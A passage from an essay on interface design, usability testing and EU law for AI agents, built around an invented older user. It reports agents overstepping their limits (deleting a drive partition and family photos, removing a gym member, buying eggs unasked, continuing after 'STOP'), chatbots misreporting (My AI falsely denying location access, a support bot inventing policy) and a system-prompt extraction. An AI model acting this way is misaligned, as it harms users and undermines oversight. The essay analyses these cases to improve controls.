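Regaining control doesn't reverse what has already happened. In another 42 of the incidents, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a proper remedy. Google's Antigravity coding agent was supposed to clear temporary files from one project but deleted everything on a user's drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

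Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an agent's actions can be undone depends on what its permissions allow it to destroy, and that an interface cannot add undo afterwards. They are right about deletion, since an undo button needs something to restore from. A service can make a deletion reversible by keeping the old copy for a month, or make an email reversible by waiting thirty seconds before sending it, but it has to set this up before the agent acts.

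Other effects cannot be undone by restoring a saved copy. Once a buyer has read a home address, or a stranger has read a shared chat, deleting the message does not make them forget it. A company may refuse to refund a purchase. An agent can also affect people who never used it. One agent, while exploring what it could do in a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list. When the user asked it to put the member back, it reported that it couldn't.

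## Design principles and how far they help

Designers have to plan most protections, such as an undo, before an agent acts. The best-known general advice comes from Microsoft. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) reduced 168 recommendations from research and industry to 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tested on 20 popular products. The guidelines are older than today's chatbots. Ziems and colleagues consider such principles a strong foundation but think they need adapting to systems that can generate almost anything.

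Cohoon (2026), who studies users at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, offers more recent advice on AI tools. She wants designers to help people with their first request, let them foresee consequences, give them easy ways to stop or undo an action, and present results in a form they can judge. Her advice draws on interviews with researchers and technologists and on usability principles that Molich and Nielsen published in 1990.

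An invented example can show what these principles mean in practice. An AI assistant sorts email and books appointments for Ruth, a 74-year-old retired bus driver who knows little about software or medicine.

### Redesigning Ruth's assistant

Microsoft's first two guidelines are to make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it, and the welcome screen is the obvious place to start.

| Before | After |
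|---|---|
| Welcome! Your AI assistant takes care of your inbox and appointments. Button: "Allow all" | This assistant can sort your email and book, move or cancel appointments. It cannot judge whether a symptom is serious. It sometimes puts a letter in the wrong folder, so look in "Not sure" once a day. It will not send or delete anything until you press Yes. Button: "Continue" |

The last sentence of the new text is safe to print only if it describes an enforced rule, not just an instruction to the model.

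Ruth then reaches the main screen, where she sees an empty box and has no idea what to type. Some of Cohoon's interviewees were tired of rewording requests until they worked, and Cohoon recommends built-in help with writing requests.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| An empty box labelled "Ask me anything" | Buttons: "Show today's important letters", "Book an appointment", "Find an old email". Below them, a box labelled "Or say what you need in your own words" |

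The buttons show Ruth what she can ask for, and she can type any other request in the box. The labels have to use words she knows. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) watched eight artists and hobbyists try an image generator. Terms such as "training dataset" confused many of them, and one said, "I just type in the box that looks like it's for typing."

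Some actions need a preview. Suppose the hospital gives Ruth a scan on the morning of her eye appointment.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Resolve calendar conflict? Buttons: "OK", "Cancel" | If you press Yes, the assistant will cancel your eye appointment on Tuesday at 10:00, because your hospital scan is at 10:30. The eye clinic's next free appointment is in six weeks. Buttons: "Yes, cancel the eye appointment", "No, keep both for now" |

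On the old screen, Ruth can't tell whether "Cancel" would cancel the appointment or just close the question. The new screen shows the six-week wait, the fact most likely to change her mind. This figure has to come from the clinic's booking system, because a guess by the model could mislead her more than no figure at all.

The next principle is to prefer steps that Ruth can reverse, and to make the cautious option the default.

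| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Clean up 2,140 old emails? Button: "Clean up" | Move 2,140 newsletters and adverts to a folder called "Old post"? This deletes nothing, and you can move them back at any time. Buttons: "Show me the list", "Move them", "Leave them" |

Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked the agent Claude Cowork to clean up a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Moving the files to another folder would have kept them accessible. Listing the affected items also helps, because Ruth cannot assess "2,140 old emails" but would recognise her sister's name among the senders.

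Cancelling an appointment is harder to reverse, since another patient may take Ruth's slot. The assistant should therefore book a new appointment before it cancels the old one.

Months later, an update adds a feature and the company redesigns the menus.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| We've refreshed your experience! Button: "Got it". The Stop button is now inside a menu called "Agent controls". | The assistant can now pay bills. This feature is off. Your other settings are the same, and the Stop button has not moved. Buttons: "Leave it off", "Tell me more" |

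This follows Guidelines 14 (update cautiously) and 18 (tell users about changes). A summary for designers, also titled *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson, 2019), notes that consistency is a classic design rule but is harder to achieve with AI, which may learn and change. The company can't guarantee that a new model will sort every letter as the old one did, but it can easily keep the Stop button in the same place.

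Finally, Ruth types "dizzy since the new tablets, get me in with the doctor sometime".

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Dizziness is a common side effect. I've booked you in with your doctor in three weeks. | This assistant cannot tell whether your dizziness can wait. A nurse at your clinic can advise you, and answers the phone until 6 pm. If you have fainted or have chest pain, call an ambulance now. Buttons: "Call the nurse", "Send the nurse my message first" |

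Microsoft's list of guidelines once had a separate item for giving users a way to reach a human. Amershi and her team found few examples of this when they inspected 13 products, so they merged it into Guideline 10, under which a system should ask or do less when it is unsure. It should probably be a separate item for a product used by someone like Ruth, who can't correct medical advice herself.

The screen should also make clear that a person will answer. Wang and colleagues describe an AI support agent called "Sam" at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Sam told customers about a company policy that did not exist, and they took this for an official statement from a company representative.

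### What researchers have tested

Most of the direct evidence on Microsoft's guidelines comes from Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. They ran a separate survey for each guideline. Participants read descriptions of two fictional office products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it, and chose which they would rather use. Sixteen of the 18 surveys worked, with 1,043 participants in total. The table combines their results with experiments on permissions and undo from earlier sections.

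| Principle | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State abilities | Tested for preference | 86% of 64 people preferred a specific list of features to a vague promise |
| State limits | Judgement | The survey failed |
| Offer choices beside the blank box | Judgement | Interviews about people's difficulties |
| Preview consequential actions | Partly tested | People approved fewer unsafe requests when prompts gave more information |
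| Prefer reversible steps | Partly tested | A file system that held back agents' changes let users reject damage |
| Keep controls in the same place | Partly tested for preference | 81% of 68 people preferred a menu that changed in part to one that changed completely, but this was during use and not after an update |
| Offer a human expert | Judgement | The survey on Guideline 10 tested a list of word suggestions, not a handover to a person |

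The failed survey on limits is useful for Ruth's welcome screen. One product introduced its slide designs with "Here are designs you might like" and the other with "Here are designs you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the two descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. A small hedge such as "might" is therefore a poor warning. The redesigned screen instead describes a mistake the assistant makes and shows Ruth where to look for it. This seems more likely to work, but it is untested.

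The survey on conveying consequences failed for a different reason. One product displayed a message after the user pressed a Like or Dislike button, and the other only changed the button's colour. Most participants took the colour change as feedback too, so the comparison could not show what happens when a product gives no feedback.

Even the successful surveys measured only opinions about written descriptions. Nobody used a product, so the results can't show whether people would have predicted what a control does or noticed when it failed. People can also prefer a design that is worse for them. All but one of 65 participants preferred a spreadsheet program that explained its suggestions, but Li and colleagues warn that explanations can make people trust AI too much.

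The participants also had little in common with Ruth. They were paid online workers who already used that kind of software, about two thirds had some background in computing, and only 14 were aged 65 to 74.

### When the principles conflict

A simple screen is easier to understand partly because it leaves things out. Ruth's three buttons hide dozens of other things her assistant can do, and its list of important letters hides the rest of her post. In one of the surveys by Li and colleagues, a document editor explained abbreviations. One version gave only the meanings relevant to the user's workplace and document, and the other always gave a standard dictionary list. Of 66 people, 26 (39%) preferred the dictionary list. Eleven found the tailored meanings too limiting, and six worried about errors or trust.

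Ruth's assistant can reduce this problem with a "Show everything" button that always leads to the full inbox. The designer also has to choose what always stays visible. Stop, undo and the list of permissions are the best candidates, because people need them in a hurry or when something has already gone wrong.

Previews also have a drawback, because people tire of answering prompts. Suppose the assistant sorts 30 emails, sends two replies and changes one appointment in a day. If it asked about every action, Ruth would get 33 prompts, 30 of them about sorting she could undo. With prompts only for the replies and the appointment, she would get three and could think about each one.

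But she may find a reversible mistake too late to undo the harm. She can still move a hospital letter out of "Old post" next month, but by then she may have missed the scan. A daily summary of sorted letters would help, and anything that mentions a date or a clinic should probably stay in the main inbox.

Cutting prompts can also make people feel more in control. In another survey, 81% of 68 people preferred an email program that held back notifications while they were busy, and on average they felt more in control with it. However, five of the 13 who preferred constant notifications gave control as their reason. Designers can't satisfy both groups with one default, so it makes sense to let users choose.

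The third conflict is between adapting to each user and staying predictable. People seem to want both. In the surveys, 82% preferred a product that learned from their past choices, and 81% preferred the one whose menu changed less. Ruth might be pleased if her grandson's emails began to appear at the top, but she would like it less if the assistant stopped asking for her approval because she had approved ten cancellations in a row.

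An assistant can reasonably adapt the content it shows, but only the user should change its buttons and permissions. Users also need a setting that reliably turns off content adaptation. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT began to address people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, including people who had turned off memory and personalisation.

### Fitting answers to the user's expertise

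To explain things well, an assistant has to know roughly what its user already understands. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested whether a model can work this out from a question alone. They gave GPT-4o the same questions five times and asked it to rate the asker on a five-step scale from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". Its ratings often changed between runs, and some methods returned "unknown" more than 80% of the time on one set of questions.

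The wording of a question is a poor guide to the user's expertise because anyone can copy technical language. If Ruth pastes in a line from a hospital letter about her "eGFR", a measure of kidney function, she may sound like a nurse, but an answer written for a nurse would be useless to her.

Cao and Huang's system therefore begins by asking a question about what the person knows or how they reason about the subject. It uses the reply to fill in a short profile, then writes an answer for that level. It needed 1.2 questions on average. In tests with human participants, it identified the right level in 56% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. A method that relied on past conversations was right in 16% to 20% of cases, about the same as picking one of the five levels at random.

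The researchers gave each participant a level to act out and a list of concepts that someone at that level would know, so participants may have revealed their level more clearly than real users would. The answers participants received also got better ratings for suiting their level, but those ratings don't show that a real novice would have understood the answers. Still, one question such as "Has anyone explained this test to you before?" takes very little of Ruth's time.

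Some people would rather experiment than be taught. Liu and colleagues gave 17 artists and hobbyists a simple guide to how image generators work. Many found it helpful for understanding the AI but still preferred to experiment, because they felt that guidance could limit their creativity. Experimenting does little harm when a failure is just a bad picture, but Ruth would need a practice inbox to experiment as safely.

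### Interfaces generated for each user

A model can now design the interface as well as write the answer. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that produces a complete interactive web page for each request. When asked to explain fractals, for example, it made a page with sliders that build the shapes step by step.

Raters compared the system's generated pages with other formats on 92 requests that people had sent to chatbots. They preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted reply in 82.8% of comparisons and the ordinary reply in 13.9%. When the alternative was a page made by a human web developer, they preferred the developer's page in 50.0% of comparisons and the generated one in 35.3%. The raters saw finished pages, whereas a real user may have to wait a minute or two for one. The generated pages also occasionally contain faults.

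This could help Ruth with information, for example by turning her hospital letter into a large-print chart of which tablets to take at breakfast and which at bedtime. But the study measured which pages people liked, not whether they understood them better, and it did not test controls over an inbox or a calendar. If the model redesigned the cancellation screen each time, Ruth couldn't learn where the safe button was.

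*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that learns a person's taste from a written description and eight choices between pairs of designs, then uses it to pick among generated screens. This kind of personalisation does not ensure that people understand the controls, because someone can like the look of a screen and still misread its buttons.

A reasonable compromise is to let the model generate the middle of the screen and keep a fixed frame around it with Stop, undo and permissions. Leviathan and colleagues found that small changes to the instructions gave all the generated pages a consistent style. Such instructions are enough for colours and fonts, but ordinary program code should draw the frame.

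### Older people, low literacy and second languages

Designers often suggest voice for older users, since it avoids small text and menus. *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026) combined a voice chatbot for a retirement community with lessons on how such systems work. Residents' technical understanding improved significantly, and they found the system more transparent. Their general trust in it did not rise significantly, but they became more attentive to whether its information was accurate, which is arguably a better result than more trust.

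The chatbot was still only marginally usable, and people aged 80 and over had particular trouble. The study concludes that voice alone is not enough for people whose movement and senses are declining. A designer who measured only understanding would have missed these problems. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026), a reflection on research with older adults, also reports that no single number accurately measures whether an assistant succeeds.

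A model can simplify text for people who find reading hard. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) tested this at Google with 4,563 participants and 31 texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. People randomly assigned to read a version simplified by a model scored 3.9 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions about the content than those assigned the original.

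Unlike most of the evidence on these principles, this result measures comprehension. The gain is real but small, and it is an average over all participants, so it doesn't show how much people with low literacy benefited. Simplifying a text can also remove something important, such as an instruction to take a tablet on an empty stomach, so Ruth's assistant should keep the original letter one tap away.

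Second-language users may get worse answers from the model itself, which rewording the screen cannot fix. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that the models it tested gave worse answers to people with less formal education or weaker English, and the worst to people with both. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. These models are long outdated, and current ones may treat people more equally.

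An assistant that asks about expertise, however, might give people who say they are beginners less accurate answers instead of clearer ones, so developers should check for this before they build one. In Cao and Huang's tests, ratings for factual accuracy did not fall when the system adapted its answers, which is encouraging. A developer could test for the problem by sending the same medical question in fluent and in halting English and comparing the facts in the replies.

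### Could users just ask?

If models keep improving, Ruth may not need most of these screens. She could say "put my eye appointment back" or "never book anything on the days my daughter visits", and the assistant would find the right setting or create the rule. She wouldn't have to learn where anything was, so redesigned menus wouldn't affect her. She could use her voice or another language, and ask again if she didn't understand the reply. She could also ask for things that no designer had planned a setting for.

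There is some evidence that this suits older people. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 34 people aged 63 to 91 judged a model's answers to requests for help with technology. They said they could follow the solution in 81.6% of responses, and "maybe" in another 13.1%. They also felt able to answer the model's follow-up questions. But these were predictions, since they did not have to carry out the steps. Many were also confident with mobile devices, and ten of the 27 who reported their education had a master's degree or a doctorate, so Ruth might find the same instructions harder.

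Users can ask a system about its controls, but the answer may be wrong. In April 2023 Snapchat began giving all its users a chatbot called My AI. When people asked whether it knew where they were, it replied, "I do not have access to your location information." But it then told one of them where the nearest McDonald's was. *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023) reports similar results from Fortune's own test.

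David An, a student and software developer, persuaded Snap's chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. These included the user's city and local time, and a direction not to mention the location unless it was "particularly relevant". Kahn and Robison conclude that Snap seems to have instructed the chatbot to deny having access to the location. But the instruction they quote was only to avoid mentioning it, so the model may have denied having access without being instructed to. Either way, the user got a false answer that sounded certain.

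The actual control was whether a person shared their location with Snapchat. According to Snap's *An Explainer* (2023), My AI could use the location only if they had already done so. A notice at first use explained that the chatbot might use information people had shared with Snapchat. Snap changed My AI to make clear when it knew a location and when it did not. Snap also said that if someone stopped sharing, the change might take "a little time" to reach the chatbot. During that time, even a user who had found the right switch could have wrongly concluded that it didn't work.

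Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher whom Kahn and Robison interviewed, thought it very reasonable to expect a chatbot to explain its privacy settings, but warned that asking it does not replace reading the privacy statement. She is right, but few people will read one, and those who ask the chatbot instead may not know what to ask. For example, Snap says it also uses location to personalise ads, but users would not learn this by asking "Do you know where I am?"

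My AI is an old case, and today's models are much more capable. But even an excellent model can't report a setting that it has no way to check. Developers can fix this by having program code look up the setting and display it whenever the user asks about it. The model can then explain the setting in plain words, and the user can see whether the explanation matches the display.

Better models also don't prevent every failure. Wang and colleagues argue that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the product, so the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. In one of their cases, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31. A better model might have understood that he only wanted information, but an enforced rule requiring approval for every purchase would have stopped the order even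 if the model misunderstood him.

Conversation is therefore a good way for Ruth to find and understand her controls, but a weak replacement for them. If she asks, "Can you cancel my appointments without telling me?", the assistant should answer in a sentence and show her the switch for that setting, including whether it is on or off, so she can change it herself.

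## Testing whether people can use the controls, and what the law requires

A designer who gives Ruth a clear switch still has to watch people like her use it to find out whether she understands it. The surveys on Microsoft's guidelines mostly measured preferences rather than understanding.

### Predicting, noticing and recovering

In a prediction test, the researcher shows people a control and, before they use it, asks what it will do. The researcher then compares their answers with what the system does. For the button that tidies Ruth's inbox, the questions might be where the newsletters will go, whether a hospital letter could be among them, and how she would get one back. Open questions should come first, because a list of possible answers can give away the right one. Sarter and Woods used this kind of test when they asked pilots how to abandon a takeoff.

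Guessing inflates scores on yes-or-no questions. Suppose people answer 70% of them correctly. If they know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess the rest, getting half of those right, then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.70

so *k* is 0.40, and they knew only 40% of the answers. This assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. Many will instead have a definite but mistaken belief, so it helps to ask how sure they are. Someone who is sure and wrong is in more danger than someone who is unsure and looks before pressing.

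Writing the answer key tests the control itself. If a typed rule works only when the model happens to follow it, the developer can't write down what the rule will do, and clearer wording won't make it predictable.

A second method is to give people ordinary work with an agent and plant errors in what the agent does or displays, without warning them. The agent might leave March out of a year's invoice total, or display a rule as active when it doesn't apply. The researcher records whether people notice, how long they take and what they do next. The researcher also counts false alarms, because a person who distrusted everything would catch every error. The errors should be rare, because frequent ones keep people unusually alert, as they may have done in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. But rare errors make the test longer. If one action in 50 is faulty, a participant has to review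 about 500 actions to encounter ten errors.

Recovery tests begin with something already going wrong. For example, an agent starts sending the wrong message to a list of guests, and the participant has to stop it, say who has received the message, and repair what can be repaired. The important measure is the time until the agent halts, including any delay after the participant presses Stop. If an agent deletes five files a second and halts after 20 seconds, it will have deleted 100 files.

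The researcher can also rig the Stop button so that one background process keeps running, and see whether anyone notices. The test has to resemble real use closely enough to reveal the failure, which Summer Yue's rehearsal on a small inbox did not. Repeating the test some weeks later without a reminder also makes sense, because people rarely need a Stop button and may forget where it is.

### Why ratings and simulated users are not enough

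Asking people whether they feel in control is much cheaper than testing whether they are, but in Yan's permission experiment participants reported high control even in the group with the weakest protection. A person who never notices a failure has no reason to give a lower rating. Feelings still matter, since someone who feels helpless may give up a useful tool. It is best to ask after the other tests, because high confidence combined with poor results suggests that the design misleads people.

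Benchmarks are weak for a different reason, because they usually test the model without its user. In the Oxford trial, models did well alone but were much less successful at helping people. Bean and colleagues concluded that neither medical benchmarks nor simulated patients had predicted these failures. They recommend systematic testing with human users before companies release such systems to the public.

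A language model playing Ruth would probably read every word on the screen, and it wouldn't press "OK" out of habit. A developer could instruct it to be careless or confused, but it would be acting out someone's idea of Ruth's confusion. Simulated users are still good for finding dead ends and broken buttons cheaply before people try the product. Newer models may imitate people better than the models in the trial did, but the developer would still need a test with people to check that the models make the same mistakes.

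### What a small test can show

Suppose 15 people try to stop an agent and all of them succeed. The true failure rate could still be fairly high, because 15 people might simply have been lucky. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all 15 succeed is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

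So nearly one user in five might fail. The same formula gives the figures for larger tests. The last column shows how likely each test is to miss a problem that affects one user in 20.

| People tested, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance of missing a problem that affects 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 46% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost zero |

A shortcut is to divide three by the number of people, which gives 20%, 5% and 1%. If one of the 15 fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 28% instead of 20%.

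Small tests are much better at revealing a bad design than at proving that a design is good. If five of 15 people press the wrong button, the true failure rate is at least 14%, with 95% confidence, and the designer can start fixing the screen without testing 300 more people.

These figures apply only if the participants resemble the product's users. Testing 15 computing students reveals little about Ruth. Fifteen people who each try four tasks also don't count as 60 people, because someone who struggles with one task will often struggle with the next.

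Even 300 successes may not be enough for a popular product, since 1% of a million users is 10,000 people. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take a test of about 3,000 people with no failures. Few companies will run a test that large, so protection against rare disasters has to come mainly from enforced rules and reversible actions, which don't depend on every user understanding the screen.

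### Counting blocked errors and finished work together

An agent that refuses every request never oversteps, but it is useless. A company could therefore report that its controls block 100% of harmful actions without mentioning that they also block everything else. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting how many legitimate requests people approved as well as how many unsafe ones.

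The two rates can also mislead if harmful actions make up a far larger share of actions in a test than in daily use. Suppose a strict design blocks 90% of harmful actions but also stops 40% of useful ones, while a lighter design blocks 80% and stops 5%. In a test with 100 actions of each type, the strict design blocks ten more harmful actions and stops 35 more useful ones, which might be acceptable. But if the agent attempts 1,000 useful actions for every ten harmful ones in daily use, the strict design blocks one more harmful action and stops 350 more useful ones.

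That could still be worthwhile if the harmful action is deleting a company's database. For most tasks, though, users would probably turn the strict design off. A good test report therefore includes both results, at a realistic ratio, and the number of people who turned the protection off.

### The example of medical devices

Makers of medical devices already run tests much like these. The 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, describes the evidence the agency looks for when mistakes in using a device could cause serious harm. The guidance is not binding. Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits affect the way they use equipment.

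The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, such as setting the dose on an insulin pump, in which a mistake or omission could seriously hurt someone. It then tests the finished design under realistic conditions, with people who resemble the real users and have had no more training than those users would get. Testers look for mistakes and near misses, ask questions to check whether people understand essential information, and interview them about why things went wrong.

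The FDA recommends testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a pump used by both patients and nurses should be tested with at least 30. If 15 nurses use the pump without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 18%, so the test can't prove that the pump is safe. The guidance relies more on examining each serious mistake. The manufacturer has to find the cause and consider whether a better design would prevent the mistake, even if only one person made it.

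The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out a similar process. The manufacturer describes the users and their surroundings, works out how mistakes could lead to harm, tests early versions while they are still cheap to change, and evaluates the finished interface.

US and EU law both define a medical device largely by its maker's intended purpose. An app sold to calculate insulin doses therefore counts as a medical device, but a general chatbot usually does not, even if thousands of people ask it about insulin, because its maker offers it for general use. Agents that handle email, shop or write software do not count either, nor does Ruth's assistant as long as it only books her appointments.

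The rules for updates also differ. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the FDA's approach to AI in medical software, under which a maker can specify in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will keep them safe. The maker of an email agent needs no such plan, but it could still borrow the method and treat sending, deleting, paying and stopping as critical tasks.

### Whom the EU's AI Act protects

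The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies across industries. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The law distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them. People using AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Ruth is therefore not a deployer, but a shop owner who uses an agent to send invoices is.

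Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, high-risk AI systems must come with instructions that are clear and "comprehensible to deployers". The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks, planned changes and arrangements for human oversight. A bank that uses AI to assess loans would receive them, but a loan applicant would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, sets requirements close to the tests of an intelligible control. The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", wording that sensibly allows for cases in which an instant halt would do damage. Providers must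 also help overseers stay aware of overreliance.

Article 14 is meant to protect everyone's health, safety and rights, so the public should benefit indirectly. But the bank's employee is the one who gets the stop button. The article also doesn't specify how many people must try the button or how many must succeed.

| Duty | Who receives the information or control | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: usable instructions for high-risk systems | Deployers | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
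| Article 14: oversight of high-risk systems, including a way to stop them | People assigned to oversee the system | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 50(1): notice that a person is dealing with AI | Anyone who interacts directly with the system | August 2, 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They start to apply in 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and in 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For those products, the Commission can also limit duties that those laws already cover equally well.

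Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that has sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. AI companies rarely go long without updating a product, so the exemption may not last, though that depends largely on which changes count as significant. Ferrario and Hatherley warn that an update the Act permits without a new assessment can still affect how far people should rely on the system.

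The 2026 regulation also weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the AI knowledge of their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The duty doesn't cover customers.

### A notice about AI, but not about its controls

Article 50 does cover Ruth directly. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design chatbots and agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what this means in practice. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, a large company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover,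 whichever is higher.

Under the guidelines, a notice is not clear enough if it appears only in the terms of use, lies under layers of menus, or is otherwise easy to miss. Statements such as "this system uses LLMs" are not enough either, because they name a technology without explaining what it means for the user. Providers must consider older people, children and people with disabilities when a product is likely to reach them. The guidelines also warn of "banner blindness", in which people see a notice so often that they stop paying attention to it.

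Agents have extra duties under the guidelines. They should disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for, and identify themselves again to their own user at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation.

Matt Robb's keyboard sale shows the limits of this requirement. The sale took place in Toronto, outside EU law, but under the EU guidelines the buyer should have learned that an AI was writing on Robb's behalf, and might then have checked that Robb was home. Robb already knew that Muse was an AI. He needed to know that letting it answer messages could lead to a visit. Article 50(1) requires a clear notice that the system asking for permission is an AI, but it doesn't require anyone to explain what that permission could lead to.

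Lawmakers could apply the same standard of clarity to the controls. A Stop button that an update had moved into a menu called "Agent controls" would probably fail that standard for the same reason a buried notice does.

### Proposals to regulate the screen

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue for regulating agents' interfaces directly. They analysed 22 publicly available agent systems, including commercial products and research projects, and identified six design patterns that a law could require.

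| Pattern | What the user gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | A step-by-step account of the agent's work | The stated reasons may be unfaithful, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Transfer of control | A way to pause or stop the agent, or take over the task | Some actions may already be under way |
| Watch mode | The agent works on sensitive pages, such as a bank's, only under the user's supervision | People can watch without paying attention |
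| Custom rules | A choice of when the agent must ask | Rules can be ambiguous or can disable safeguards |
| Editable memory | A way to see, correct and delete what the agent has stored | Companies can hide it deep in a menu |
| Sandbox status | A display showing whether the agent is sealed off and whether the seal is holding | A poor measure could give false reassurance |

Their main argument is that a rule about the interface can force changes to the underlying system. For example, a company can't provide a working stop button without building an agent that can stop. Many companies already offer some of these features because users like them, but a legal duty would keep companies from dropping a feature when it became inconvenient or did badly in a market test.

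Feng and colleagues would start with the patterns that companies have least reason to adopt voluntarily. They give priority to showing the state of an agent's sandbox, because few products do this, while many already show the agent's reasoning. That order makes sense for a regulator deciding where a law would change most, but it is probably wrong for a lay user. Ruth couldn't do much with a report on a sandbox, and a green light that meant only "no leak detected" could mislead her much as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. She would benefit more from a rule about stopping an agent and undoing its actions.

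They derived the patterns from existing interfaces and did not test whether people understood them. They want independent evaluators to check that each required feature exists and behaves as expected. Checking the behavior is essential. OpenClaw already had a stop command when Yue typed "STOP OPENCLAW", so a law requiring only that one exist would not have helped her.

### What happened with cookie banners

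Europe's experience with cookies shows that a screen's layout can strongly affect what people choose, even when the law requires that they be given a choice. EU privacy law generally requires websites to get consent before they store tracking files, known as cookies, on a visitor's device, and websites responded with consent pop-ups. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) examined these pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met a minimal set of legal conditions. The paper also reported an experiment with 40 people, in which removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

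Enforcement can improve this. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google then added a button to reject all cookies. But EU data protection law had imposed strict conditions for consent since 2018, so visitors had spent years clicking through unfair banners.

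Approval prompts for agents could easily end up the same way, because they also interrupt people repeatedly and the company may gain from a broad "yes". A law that only required more prompts would probably increase approval fatigue and produce a record that the user had agreed. Watch mode has a similar problem, since a company can make Ruth keep a window open but can't make her pay attention to it.

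The comparison fits stop buttons and editable memory less well, because people can ignore these controls until they want them. They are more like the unsubscribe option in marketing emails, which Feng and colleagues cite as an interface feature that several countries already require. Most people can predict what it does, and they don't have to deal with it in every message. The main risk is that companies hide it, which a rule can address by limiting the number of clicks it takes.

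Feng and colleagues conclude from privacy law that regulators should work with designers and measure how a rule affects users, in case it backfires. A law could go further and require a result instead of a feature, such as that at least nine in ten untrained people can stop the agent and correctly report what it has done. A company could show this at 95% confidence by testing 29 people with no failures, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

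Under such a rule, companies might design for the test and neglect everything else, and small firms would struggle to repeat the test after every update. A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring a new test only when an update might affect how people stop the AI, undo its actions or set its permissions. A company that kept those controls in a fixed part of the screen, run by ordinary program code, would then need to repeat the test less often than one that let the model redesign them.
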